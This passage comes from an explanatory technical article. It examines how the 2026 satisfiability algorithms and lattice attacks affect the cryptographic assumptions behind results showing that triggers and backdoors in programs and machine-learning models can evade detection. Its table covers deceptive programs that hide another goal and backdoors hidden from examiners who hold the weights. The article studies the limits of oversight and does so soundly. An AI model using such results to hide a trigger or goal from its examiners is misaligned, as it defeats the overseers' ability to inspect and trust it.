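The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Finding a trigger for P_y means finding a seed for the string y. To express this as 3-SAT, one usually adds a variable for each gate of the circuit that computes G. If the seed has 128 bits and the circuit has 100,000 gates, the formula has about 100,000 variables. To match trying all 2^128 seeds, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from about 100,000 to 128, a factor of nearly 800. Fortnow observes that, for the same reason, the new algorithm doesn't improve on what was known for the travelling salesman problem, and that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps.

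Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. It holds that no algorithm decides satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) confirms that the new algorithms don't achieve such a running time, so they don't refute this hypothesis. Because turning a formula into a circuit hardly changes its length, the hypothesis implies that no method can always decide correctly, within 2^(L^0.99) steps, whether a circuit of length L has a trigger.

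The Exponential Time Hypothesis was never known to imply one-way functions, because it concerns only worst-case hardness. Pouria Fallahpour and colleagues tried to connect the two in *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions*. A reduction is lossy if its output contains little information about its input. They proved that if one-way functions don't exist, the harder a problem is in the worst case, the longer any lossy reduction for it must take. A fast lossy reduction for k-SAT, together with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would therefore have given one-way functions. The hypothesis is no longer available as a premise, but the theorem is still valid. If satisfiability takes, say, 2^(n^0.9) steps in the worst case, a polynomial-time lossy reduction for it would still give one-way functions.

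### Attacks on lattices

Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several cryptographic schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, such as finding a grid point close to a given point. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption more efficient but may also help an attacker.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), ignoring polynomial factors, where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

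The US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures that the group considered, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use n = 256. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64, operations. But the reviewers found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of these standards. They conclude that the attack doesn't compromise the standards at present, but they expect researchers to improve it. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends reassessing the strength of the standards' keys.

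Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. It also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that ordinary computers can run on structured lattices in slightly subexponential time, using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

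Neither kind of attack is efficient in the sense the detection theorems use, so a structured-lattice problem could still provide a one-way function. The theorems also concern ordinary computers, and a quantum attack would help only an examiner who had a large quantum computer. The attacks matter more for constructions that require a lattice problem to be hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time.

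### Undisclosed weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are mathematical, but they don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

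Even a complete break of one widely used system wouldn't show that one-way functions don't exist, and the theorem about indistinguishable families needs only one function that resists attack. Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, so showing that none exist would require an efficient way to invert Levin's function. Every other candidate could then be inverted efficiently too.

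But the particular programs an examiner checks may not be the hardest possible to detect. If someone has learned to invert the function that a trigger depends on, they may be able to find the trigger, even while everyone else still believes the function is secure.

### What current obfuscation schemes assume

The results that use indistinguishability obfuscation need more than a one-way function. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction from well-founded assumptions in 2021 and a version with fewer assumptions in 2022. The later version needs three problems to be hard even for attackers who can take 2^(n^ε) steps, for some small ε > 0:

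- a problem about bilinear maps, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves;
- solving linear equations modulo a large prime when a small fraction of them are wrong;
- telling random strings from the output of a generator in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

The 2021 version also needed a lattice assumption, but the 2022 version doesn't, so the lattice attacks don't affect it. The new satisfiability algorithms do apply to the third problem. Each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so finding the seed is a k-SAT problem with one variable per seed bit, and the number of variables doesn't grow as it does for P_y. But the algorithms still take far more than 2^(n^ε) steps when ε is small.

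Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses add to the quantum threat to the bilinear-map assumption.

If efficient obfuscators exist, one-way functions follow from the much weaker assumption that satisfiability is hard in the worst case. Ilango and Lombardi (2025) point out in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* that this argument for one-way functions seems circular, because every known obfuscation scheme already assumes that some problem in NP is hard on average.

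A stronger result holds if obfuscation is secure against subexponential attacks and deciding whether a circuit with n inputs is satisfiable takes close to 2^n steps. Then there are families of one-way functions that no T-step algorithm inverts with probability above T/2^n, up to a polynomial factor. The new k-SAT algorithms don't undermine the assumption about circuit satisfiability, because a circuit may have many more gates than inputs, and converting it to a k-SAT formula usually adds a variable for each gate.

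### How the detection results depend on these assumptions

Two of the results in the table below use lattices or related tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* covers one type of model whose backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the weights. It assumes that a continuous version of a standard problem on unstructured lattices is hard. Gluch and Goldwasser's task, on which mitigation works but detection fails, relies on a kind of encryption that cryptographers usually build from lattices.

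| Claim | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient method always decides correctly whether a circuit has a trigger | P ≠ NP | None; the new algorithms are far from polynomial |
| Some families of honest and deceptive programs are indistinguishable | Any one-way function | None, unless every candidate fails |
| No feasible detector works on P_y with 128-bit seeds | A particular generator is secure at that size | Depends on the generator; the companies haven't named the systems with weaknesses |
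| Obfuscation can hide the other goal along with the trigger | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | No published break by ordinary computers; effect of the undisclosed weaknesses unknown |
| No efficient defender can recognise triggers for all polynomial-size circuits at run time | The same | The same |
| A backdoor can stay hidden from an examiner who has the weights | A problem on unstructured lattices | No known effect |
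| Mitigation can work where detection fails | Several tools, including computation on encrypted data | Quantum attacks may weaken versions that use structured lattices |

### What failed attacks are worth as evidence

The evidence for one-way functions is mostly that people have tried to invert the candidates, in some cases for a long time, and failed. For AES-128, a standard cipher, the best attack that Ilango and Lombardi cite still takes about 2^126.1 steps, about a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key.

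Such records became less convincing in 2026, when two AI companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other after it had stood for 27 years. Simpler proofs followed quickly, including an elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. Researchers had apparently overlooked an argument within their reach.

The hypothesis was also a much bolder claim than the existence of one-way functions, because a slightly faster algorithm for a single problem was enough to refute it. Refuting the existence of one-way functions requires a polynomial-time attack on every candidate.

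Failed attacks by AI systems, on the other hand, are new evidence for security. The reviewers of Anthropic's lattice work consider its failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. They have asked AI companies to publish such failures, including what the companies tried and how much effort they spent. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a cryptosystem withstood a serious attack or a brief one.
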